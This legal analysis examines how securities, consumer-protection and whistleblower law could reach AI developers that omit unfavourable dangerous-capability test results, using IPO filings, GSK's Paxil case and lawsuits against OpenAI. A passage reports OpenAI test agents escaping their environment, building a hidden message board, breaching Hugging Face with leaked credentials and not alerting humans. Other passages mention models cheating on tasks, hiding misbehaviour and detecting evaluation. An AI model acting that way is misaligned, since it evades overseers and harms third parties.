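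Nate was a private company whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million. According to prosecutors, he told investors that the app completed over 90% of purchases automatically, while the true rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. He also allegedly restricted employees' access to the internal dashboard that showed the rate.

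These cases were about whether the AI existed or worked, not whether it was dangerous. Nate's is the most useful comparison because it depends on an internal measurement that contradicted a public figure. But no choice of test set-up could explain the gap between zero and 90%, whereas a developer may honestly get 12% with one set-up and 31% with another.

The motive also differs, because these companies allegedly exaggerated what their technology could do. A developer that hides a dangerous-capability result understates its model's abilities, and investors may not mind that the model is stronger than they expected.

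### What changes when a developer lists its shares

Two frontier developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, listed in June and raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion including the extra shares its banks sold. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, published it in October, and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the offering price as $83.

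Listing makes Section 11 available. The company must also publish regular financial reports, which its chief executive and finance chief have to certify.

A public listing helps investors prove reliance under Rule 10b-5. If a company is private, an investor normally has to show that she personally relied on the false statement. If its shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflected the statement and that she relied on the price, though the company can try to rebut this. A listed developer therefore can't easily defeat a shareholder's claim by arguing that she never read its system card, whereas a government contractor may escape a fraud claim because nobody at the agency read the card.

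#### SpaceX's filing

In its June amendment, SpaceX warned investors about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes and disclosed investigations into sexualised images made with its AI products. It listed "AI deception" among its risks and said California's and New York's frontier-AI laws could impose costs. Its description of Grok covers reasoning, speed and access to posts on X, but not tests for dangerous capabilities.

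That silence isn't necessarily unlawful. An investor would have to identify a specific material fact that SEC rules required SpaceX to include, or one whose omission made a statement misleading. An internal test result would make this easier.

Critics raised concerns about xAI before the sale. According to a press report carried by Encode, a letter to investors in May described xAI's poor safety record as an "unpriced" risk. Its signatories included Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit co-founded by two people who had worked at OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* covered another letter, from SOC Investment Group, about whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for a loss of value. SEC staff can question a company about its filing and later publish their comments, so complaints like these might produce some disclosure.

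Three days before SpaceX's planned offering, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI for firing him. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his allegation that his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, rejected safety mechanisms and ignored Elon Musk's instructions to test properly. Anyone who bought shares after the lawsuit became public would struggle to claim that SpaceX had hidden Kim's allegations. But an investor could still sue over a hidden test score, because a general complaint about neglect doesn't reveal a particular result.

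#### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic wrote much more about the limits of its testing. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported on a draft of the filing in September. In the draft, Anthropic warned that models might detect when someone is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that it might not discover some of their abilities until after release.

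Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in the version Anthropic published on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will spot every capability it should restrict.

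These warnings are useful to investors, but they also protect Anthropic, because someone who bought shares after reading that tests can miss dangerous abilities can't easily claim to have been misled when a test misses one. The warnings are long, but they may not be frank. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi argues that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal business.

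A warning that something might happen can be a half-truth if it has already happened. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it allegedly knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over that warning. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case in 2024 without deciding it. A developer that already has a 31% result therefore takes a risk if it tells investors only that its models "may" cross its thresholds.

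#### Which shareholders can use Section 11?

In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors suing under Section 11 must show they bought shares covered by the misleading registration statement. Someone who bought directly in Anthropic's offering could do that. But The Tech Portal reports that ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. If those shares weren't part of the registered offering, a person who bought on the open market may not be able to prove that her shares came from it.

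Section 11 also doesn't cover the company's later annual reports unless the company uses them to sell more shares. Otherwise, investors suing over those reports have to use other provisions, such as Rule 10b-5.

### The 31% result in a prospectus

Suppose the developer whose system card reported 12% decides to go public. In its prospectus, the main part of the registration statement, it writes, "In testing, our newest model remained below our danger threshold," and doesn't mention the 31% run.

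#### Would an investor care?

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the total mix of information available. The 31% score could be material because the developer's safety framework calls for extra safeguards above 20%, so the result could have delayed the launch, raised costs or led to a fine. The developer could argue that the score was good news, since a model that is better at dangerous biology may also be better at the kind customers pay for, but that argument would be reasonable only if the score had no such consequences.

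The Supreme Court considers both how likely an uncertain event is and how much it would matter. If the 31% result creates an even chance of a delay that would cost $1 billion, the expected cost is $500 million. That is 5% of the value of a $10 billion company but only 0.05% of a $1 trillion one, so the largest developers can argue that almost no single test matters to their shareholders.

An investor's best reply is to quote what the company itself told investors. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic, for example, wrote in its draft that it believes the market will reward trustworthy AI. A developer that tells investors its safety record will make money can hardly claim that a failed safety test wouldn't matter to them. If a hidden result came out, the loss of trust might cost the company far more than the delay.

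The developer might also object that one test run proves little. Matrixx, which made the cold remedy Zicam, similarly argued that doctors' reports of some users losing their sense of smell couldn't be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. In 2011, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence. The 31% result could therefore be material even if nobody had repeated the test.

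#### Who has to have known?

Under Section 11, the developer is liable for a material misstatement even if the person who wrote the prospectus had never heard of the second run. This is a big advantage over SB 53, where the writer's good faith could help the company, and over the False Claims Act, where a relator has to prove knowledge.

The developer could weaken the claim by writing "We believe our newest model is below our danger threshold". Under *Omnicare*, investors would then have to show that omitting the run made the statement misleading about the basis for that belief. Under Rule 10b-5, they would also have to show that the company knew about the problem or was reckless.

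#### What loss must investors show?

Suppose the developer sells its shares at $80 and the price rises to $110 on the first day. Three months later, a newspaper publishes the 31% result and the price falls to $95. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that an investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must show that the falsehood caused an actual loss, not just that she paid an inflated price. An investor who bought at $110 has a paper loss of $15 a share. If bad news about the whole industry explains $5 of that, she can claim at most $10.

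She gets nothing under Section 11, because damages are measured from no more than the offering price of $80, and $95 is still above that. If the price had fallen to $70 by the time she sued, she could claim $10 a share, provided she could trace her shares to the offering. The developer would then have to prove how much of the fall had another cause.

If the developer's share price doesn't move when the test result comes out, investors will struggle to prove a loss under Rule 10b-5, however dangerous the model is. The SEC could still bring a case, because it doesn't need to show that anyone lost money.

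#### How would investors find out about the run?

Like a relator who only suspects fraud, an investor normally needs specific evidence before she can use discovery to get more. Since 1995, federal law has required a Rule 10b-5 complaint to set out specific facts that support a strong inference of intent or recklessness. Discovery normally stops while the judge considers whether to dismiss the case, including in most Section 11 suits. An investor therefore needs a leak, a government investigation, or a former employee who will tell the investor's lawyers about the test.

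## Can consumer-protection law reach a voluntary safety claim?

Consumer-protection law can reach a voluntary safety claim if the claim would mislead the people who buy the product or decide whether to use it. These laws ban deception in business even when no law required the company to run a test or talk about it. They also don't require a federal contract or a share sale, so they can cover a developer whose only customers are private subscribers.

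The closest precedent is a June 2004 suit by New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, against the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). It concerned trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children, most of which GSK had never published.

### GSK's unpublished Paxil trials

The FDA had approved Paxil only for adults, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug to other patients if they judge it appropriate. In 2002, American doctors wrote roughly 2.1 million Paxil prescriptions for children and adolescents. By the end of that year, GSK had completed three placebo-controlled trials in young people with depression and two follow-up studies. The New York Attorney General's *Complaint* sets out the results. GSK recorded suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", a label that also covered crying and mood swings.

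| Study | Did Paxil work? | Emotional lability | What GSK released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 329 | Mixed: it didn't clearly beat placebo on either main measure, but did on three of five secondary ones | 6.5% on Paxil, 1.1% on placebo | A journal article |
| 377 | It didn't clearly beat placebo on any measure | 4.4% on Paxil, 3.2% on placebo | A convention presentation in 1999 |
| 701 | Placebo did better on the main measure | 3.6% on Paxil, 1.4% on placebo | No publication |
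| Extension of 329 | Patients relapsed at the same rate as on placebo | 7.7% on Paxil, 3.0% on placebo | No publication |
| 716 | Not designed to show this, since everyone took Paxil | 6.8% of patients with depression | Interim results at a conference in 2002 |

The numbers of patients were small. In the extension of study 329, for example, 7.7% meant four people, too few to prove that Paxil caused suicidal behaviour. But three of the four had deliberately overdosed, and a doctor choosing a drug for a depressed teenager would have wanted to know that.

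An internal GSK document from 1998 set a "target" of managing the data's release to "minimise any potential negative commercial impact". It recommended a full article on study 329, the only study with some favourable conclusions. GSK later sent the published article to its sales representatives with a memo claiming that Paxil had shown "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescents.

GSK also answered doctors' questions about Paxil by letter. Letters from 2001 and 2003 left out study 701 and the four measures on which Paxil hadn't clearly beaten placebo in study 329. One letter gave the rate of emotional lability on Paxil in study 329, 6.5%, but left out the placebo rate of 1.1%, so doctors couldn't tell whether 6.5% was normal for depressed teenagers or alarmingly high.

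#### A fraud case without a broken reporting rule

Spitzer sued GSK under Executive Law 63(12), which lets New York's attorney general sue a business for repeated or persistent fraud, including the "concealment" or "suppression" of a material fact. He accused GSK of deceiving doctors, not of hiding the trials from the FDA. He argued that GSK had deceived them whether or not the full results would have changed their decision to prescribe Paxil, so he didn't need evidence from a doctor who would have decided differently. KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials* repeats a press description of this as a "novel claim".

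In GSK's defense, a law-firm article in the *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) points out that the company had given the FDA all its trials in children and had presented the available negative results at medical conventions. But doctors decide what to prescribe, and few family doctors would have seen a convention presentation from 1999. In 2003, GSK sent British doctors, but not American ones, a letter saying that the trials had failed to show that Paxil worked in young people and that reports of adverse events, including emotional lability, had doubled.

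#### A small payment and a public register

GSK settled in August 2004 for $2.5 million, equal to about 17 days of the $55 million in annual sales at issue. It admitted nothing and called the charges "unfounded", according to Psychiatric News' *GSK to Post All Study Results On Web Site* (2004).

The other terms were much more valuable. Under the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, GSK agreed to post online a summary of every trial it had sponsored and completed after 27 December 2000, for all its drugs. It also had to post older trials of drugs it was promoting if the results could matter to a doctor. For drugs already on sale, GSK had to post new results within ten months of finishing a trial. It bought advertisements for the register in seven medical journals, and its chief lawyer had to certify compliance annually for ten years. The attorney general could request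 raw data at random. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*, no other major drug company had agreed to disclose all its studies.

Spitzer's suit against GSK led to far better disclosure than the government's settlement with 3M. GSK started posting its Paxil trials eight days after Spitzer sued, while the earplug records took about 20 years to reach the public. In 2015, independent researchers who had obtained the underlying data from study 329 published a reanalysis in the *BMJ* and concluded that Paxil was neither safe nor effective for depressed adolescents.

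In 2007, Congress required companies to report the results of many drug trials on a public website, usually within a year of finishing them, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day. In 2012, GSK pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve federal cases partly over its promotion of Paxil for children.

### The Federal Trade Commission's deception test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring similar cases nationwide, because the law it enforces bans deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and whether it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that explicit claims and safety claims are material. It doesn't have to prove intent.

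The FTC also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence the company needs depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do, so a safety claim normally needs sound scientific support. If a company cites its tests, they must show what it claims. This applies to a developer that writes "Our testing shows that the model is safe", even if it ran the tests voluntarily.

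In 2025, the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for recognising AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text. Workado had trained it for academic writing, so a claim limited to that kind of writing might have been easier to defend. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it quoted a test score without explaining how the test was set up.

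Complete silence about a risk is harder to challenge as deception. In 1984, the FTC ruled on International Harvester, which knew that hot fuel could spray out of its tractors and burn the driver but hadn't properly warned farmers. The FTC held that the silence wasn't deceptive but was unfair, because it caused serious injuries that farmers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. A developer that never mentions a dangerous test result might also be charged with unfairness, but the FTC would probably need stronger evidence of likely injury than a single test score.

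The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes. The FTC can compel companies to hand over records before it sues them, but normally keeps those records confidential, so the public may learn little about the developers' tests unless the FTC files a case.

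The FTC pays no awards to whistleblowers, and a private person can't sue under the FTC Act. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. An employee with the 31% result therefore has much less financial reason to contact the FTC than the SEC.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff has to prove only one of these. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. Courts have defined "unfair" in several ways, and some courts weigh the harm a practice does against the company's reasons for it.

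The attorney general and some local prosecutors can sue without showing that anyone lost money. Since California's voters narrowed the law in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. A court can order the company to change its conduct and return customers' money, but it can't award damages. Only public officials can obtain penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

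Penalties under this law can add up quickly. In 2022, a California appeals court used it and a related advertising law to uphold about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted misleading brochures and other communications as separate violations. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would match the $1 million maximum under SB 53.

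#### The states' suits against OpenAI

Bonta's suit against OpenAI is the nearest AI equivalent of the Paxil case. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI promised safety and security while developing models that cheat on tasks, hide their misbehaviour and attack third parties. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he is also seeking financial penalties.

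Bonta can prove a fraudulent practice without showing that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. That is an important advantage over SB 53, under which good faith can excuse a misleading statement. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports after the breach and had strengthened its safeguards. That is good evidence that it became more open after July, but it doesn't show whether its earlier assurances were accurate.

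OpenAI has since made another promise that plaintiffs could use. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that in September the company published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI then kept a serious incident from the public, a prosecutor could compare its silence with this policy.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts advertisements that present ChatGPT as safe and reliable with evidence of its errors, including a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. That study covered several companies' chatbots and used none of OpenAI's internal tests, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)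 reports a maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation.

The complaint also refers to mass shooters who had used ChatGPT. OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged two alleged gunmen to seek real-world support, according to Action News Jax. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

### The suit over the Hugging Face breach

The first suit over OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face came from a nonprofit that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has ever hacked. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Its complaint draws on OpenAI's technical report and on a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny gives this timeline from the complaint:

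- By 26 May, OpenAI's agents had used a flaw in Artifactory, an internal software tool, to reach the internet.
- On 26 June, they took administrator control of Artifactory.
- On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised copy offline.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests, and the agents soon built a new hidden message board.
- On 10 and 11 July, they used leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face and then planted a malicious dataset that exposed more of its secrets.

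The agents went from a single machine to administrator access across several of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. Some wrote in their reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and none tried to notify a human.

The dates also bear on whether OpenAI promised constant oversight in good faith. It restarted the tests two days after taking the compromised copy offline. That decision is easier to defend if its staff thought they had fixed an ordinary software fault.

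But LASST's main claim is that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, not that it made a misleading promise. Breaking that law would make the attack an unlawful business practice. According to Business Today, the group also argues that making outsiders bear the consequences of unsafe decisions is "a fundamentally unfair business practice". LASST wants an order that bars OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, and isn't asking for damages.

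The computer-crime law covers someone who "knowingly" gains access or causes it. LASST relies on AB 316, a California law that stops a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But blocking that defence doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. LASST's best evidence of knowledge is probably that OpenAI had turned off the filters against cyberattacks and had already seen its test environment compromised once.

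LASST also has to show that it lost money or property. It claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, other groups and the public about the breach. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in the California Medical Association's lawsuit against the insurer Aetna over a policy on referrals. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. The court held that this time can count as a loss if it was spent responding to a threat to the group's mission and not just preparing for the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that LASST, which exists to bring lawsuits about risky technology, was doing its normal work.

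OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", and the court doesn't appear to have ruled on it. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told reporters that he sued because Hugging Face wasn't going to. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face earlier that month. Hugging Face would have been a much stronger plaintiff because it could show what the agents took and what the attack cost.

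### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and Whitmer is one of their lawyers. The nonprofits want the court to freeze the development of more advanced models.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies "have been frank" about the danger and are going ahead anyway. This is almost the reverse of a case about hidden test results. The complaint quotes Altman on the end of the world and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might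 be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

A developer therefore can't protect itself from every plaintiff by publishing warnings about risk. The warnings that protect Anthropic against shareholders also help the nonprofits argue that it knew the risks and continued. If courts treated every warning as an admission, developers could become less frank.

The nonprofits probably won't get the freeze. California judges can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated economic policy, and whether five companies should stop building AI seems a clear example. A narrower order, such as one requiring the companies to isolate their test systems, would be easier to justify. The suit could lead to discovery about safety tests, but only if it survives the companies' attempts to have it dismissed.

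Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment and that the other companies didn't immediately respond. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on this suit either.

### Discovery in injury suits

People who claim that a chatbot hurt them or a relative have a more direct way to obtain test records. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT was to blame for the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists their claims, which include defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and breach of the Unfair Competition Law.

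A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about or could have discovered, so the family has a strong argument for seeing OpenAI's tests of how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users, the discussions of those tests and any warnings from staff. The company can't easily object that the tests were voluntary, because a judge decides discovery requests by whether the records are relevant, not whether a law required them.

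The Raines alleged in their complaint that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week. They made this allegation before discovery, and similar claims had appeared in the press in 2024, when OpenAI denied cutting corners. Without the test schedule or sworn testimony, it remains an allegation. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam's death.

Internal records disclosed in one lawsuit can quickly turn up in another. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its conversion from a nonprofit, and in May 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his private diary to the jury. Less than a month later, Florida quoted them in its complaint, including the line "Making the money for us sounds great and all". Although the diary isn't a test record, another plaintiff could just as easily quote a log read aloud at the Raines' trial.

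Discovery only covers records relevant to the injury, though, so a grieving family could probably obtain tests about self-harm but not about biological weapons. Defendants can also use discovery to request information from the family. OpenAI's lawyers asked the Raines for a list of people who had attended Adam's memorial, a request that could easily discourage other families from suing.

Protective orders and early settlements can keep the records from the public, as they can in qui tam suits. Many companies' terms of service also require private arbitration of consumer disputes, which has no jury and usually no public record. An arbitration clause between a company and its users doesn't bind an attorney general, which is another reason government suits are better for disclosure.

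### Did the claim persuade anyone?

A private plaintiff who sues over a deceptive statement in California usually has to show that she relied on it, but few subscribers read system cards before they pay for a chatbot. The California Supreme Court made such suits easier in 2011, when it let customers sue the lock maker Kwikset over false "Made in U.S.A." labels. The locks worked, but the customers said they wouldn't have bought them without the labels.

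The Kwikset ruling could help in an AI case because an undisclosed score on a weapons evaluation doesn't affect how well a chatbot drafts emails. A subscriber could still argue that she chose the developer because it claimed to be careful, and that she wouldn't have paid a reckless one. Her argument would be much more convincing if the claim had appeared on the sign-up page rather than deep in a technical report.

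Vague claims are a problem in consumer-protection cases, as they are in securities cases. OpenAI's alleged promise of "constant oversight" is more specific than most safety claims, because a judge can ask who was watching and when.

### Is a system card protected speech?

Developers may also argue that the First Amendment protects what they publish about safety. Governments have much more freedom to restrict misleading commercial speech than scientific or political speech, so the strength of this defense depends largely on whether a court classifies a system card as commercial speech.

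In the 1990s, Nike faced criticism over its suppliers' factories and defended itself in press releases and letters to newspapers and university officials. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that Nike's statements about working conditions were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. In 2002, the California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky on this point, four to three, reasoning that Nike was a business making factual statements about its own operations to potential customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the issue, and Nike settled.

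By that reasoning, a system card is probably commercial speech if the developer uses it to win customers. The developer's best counterargument is that it writes the card for researchers and that reasonable scientists disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities. This argument should protect an honest judgement about a disputed test, but it is a weak defence for omitting a score the developer already has.

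Even a weak speech defence can delay disclosure. In California, a defendant sued over speech about a public issue can ask a judge to dismiss the suit early, and the request normally pauses discovery. The procedure doesn't apply to suits by the attorney general or to some cases about commercial speech.

### The 31% result on a sign-up page

Suppose the developer that omitted the 31% run from its system card writes on its sales page for $20 monthly subscriptions, "Our testing shows that the model remains below our danger threshold."

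The FTC would have a good case. The sentence cites tests, and the developer's own tests gave conflicting results. The 12% run alone doesn't seem to be a reasonable basis for the claim unless the developer had a sound reason to reject the 31% run, such as leaked answers. The developer would probably argue that the claim wasn't material to subscribers, because a biological weapon threatens the public in general. The FTC could respond with its presumption that safety claims are material, and with any evidence that business customers had asked about the risk.

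California's attorney general could use the same facts and obtain penalties as well. If 100,000 Californians subscribed through that page and the judge treated each sale as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. A judge would be unlikely to impose that much if nobody had been hurt.

A subscriber who sued for herself would have spent $240 in a year. Since the chatbot worked, a court would probably return only the extra amount she paid because of the safety claim, which might be close to nothing. She might also argue that the claim was unlawful because it broke SB 53's ban on misleading statements. California courts have let private plaintiffs base suits on violations of other laws unless the legislature ruled it out, but it is uncertain whether plaintiffs could use SB 53 this way.

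If the page had said only "The model scored 12% with basic tools", all three would have a much weaker case. If the developer had never mentioned the test, they would have to argue that its silence was unfair, or that other claims on the page were misleading without the result.

The most useful order would probably look like the one New York negotiated with GSK. The developer would publish a summary of every run of its dangerous-capability tests, including failed and abandoned runs, and a senior officer would certify each year that the list was complete. The developer could withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. Customers could then see both the 12% and the 31% results, with the set-up for each, without waiting for a trial.

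## What protects an employee who discloses the results?

Regulators, investors and customers can't act on a test result they don't know about, so most legal routes depend on an employee who has seen the result and is willing to disclose it. She could lose her job and her shares in the company, and the company could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

In the US, an employee's protection depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells, because no single law covers everyone who discloses such results. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research group, describes a patchwork of federal and state statutes, court rulings and company policies.

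### Six laws that might protect her

| Law | Who can use it | What she may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee in California | A suspected violation of any law or regulation | A government agency, her manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Her job, lost pay and other damages, a penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks at a frontier developer | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's duties on developers | The attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a safety colleague who can investigate | Court orders and legal fees; no damages spelled out |
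| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | Fraud involving federal money | The government, her lawyer or her employer | Her job, double back pay, other losses, legal fees |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud on shareholders, some other frauds, and violations of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress or her manager | Her job, back pay with interest, other losses |
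| Dodd-Frank Act | Anyone who has reported to the SEC | A suspected violation of securities law | The SEC, in writing | Her job, double back pay, legal fees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and former staff | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Her employer, an authority such as the AI Office, or sometimes the public | Depends on the member state |

Section 1102.5 is probably the most useful of these, because most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, so she can be wrong and still have protection. In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that a report can count as a disclosure even if the person receiving it already knew about the violation. In that case, a bartender had complained to a nightclub's owner about her unpaid wages. An AI developer therefore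 couldn't argue that an engineer's report wasn't a disclosure just because her manager had already seen the 31% score.

To win under section 1102.5, she has to show that her report contributed to the firing. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway. SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley use similar tests. In a 2024 case against the bank UBS, the Supreme Court held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't have to prove that the company meant to retaliate.

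Companies seldom admit why they fired someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

The False Claims Act protects employees who try to stop fraud on the government. A laboratory technician who complained to her manager about false leak-test certificates would be protected even if she never sued. An engineer who says only that a model is dangerous, without suggesting that anyone has cheated the government, might not be.

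Sarbanes-Oxley covers listed companies, so it has applied to SpaceX since June 2026 and to Anthropic since November, but not to OpenAI. An employee has 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department. Dodd-Frank allows years and also covers private companies, but it doesn't protect employees who have reported only internally. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had contacted the SEC. In 2018, the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank didn't protect him.

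The EU Directive has covered reports about the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office runs an online channel where people can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. This is a good option for someone in a developer's Dublin or Paris office. But each member state enforces the Directive through its own laws, so European courts may not be able to protect the job of an engineer in San Francisco who writes to the AI Office. Section 1102.5 probably wouldn't help her either, because it covers violations of American law.

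A retaliation suit can make test results public. The employee doesn't have to prove that the system card was misleading, but the 31% run is her best evidence that she had good reason to think so, and she can demand the records in discovery. This works much better in open court than in private arbitration. SB 53 allows companies to require arbitration (Luskin 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*), but Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't let them require it in advance.

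### When the danger is legal

Section 1102.5 protects only reports of lawbreaking. LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that users can trick its model into giving extremely effective help with a biological weapon. If the company broke no law by releasing the model, section 1102.5 wouldn't protect an employee who warned the government of the danger.

The gap has narrowed since LawAI wrote this, because California has passed SB 53, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reports that the developer's claim "Our testing shows that the model remains below our threshold" is a half-truth is now reporting a suspected violation of law, and Section 1102.5 protects that report whatever her job is.

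California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI probably helps employees too, because it treats misleading safety statements as a violation of state law (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). A developer would find it hard to argue that an employee was unreasonable to believe its own safety claims violated state law.

The gap remains when the developer has said nothing about the test and its framework didn't promise one. It can also remain when the risk is serious but not catastrophic. In another of LawAI's examples, a company hides tests showing that its model can help terrorists build and use conventional explosives, and makes false statements about the results. LawAI concludes that SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who reported this. That seems right, but the false statements might violate consumer-protection law,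 in which case section 1102.5 would apply.

Some other states don't require a violation. Illinois protects any employee with a good-faith belief that her employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Sayidali and colleagues also name New York as an exception to the usual focus on lawbreaking. An engineer in a developer's New York office may therefore have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco who reports the same lawful omission. The EU Directive partly relaxes this requirement by covering conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without clearly breaking them.

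### SB 53's narrow class of safety staff

SB 53 protects some warnings about lawful conduct, but only when they come from an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of a critical safety incident. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, notes that this excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors, and employees whose work doesn't directly address those risks. A product engineer who comes across the 31% run in a shared folder probably doesn't qualify.

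Luskin's other criticisms include:

- The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which is a very high bar.
- The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, although such activity can be dangerous.
- The law refers to "a federal authority" without naming any agencies, and it's unclear whether a member of Congress counts.
- It doesn't spell out back pay, compensation or punitive damages.

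Luskin says an employee must show that the risk is foreseeable and material, not just that she believed in good faith that it existed. This somewhat overstates her burden, because the statute requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. But a company can still contest whether her belief was reasonable, and an employee who has just lost her salary can't easily afford a long dispute.

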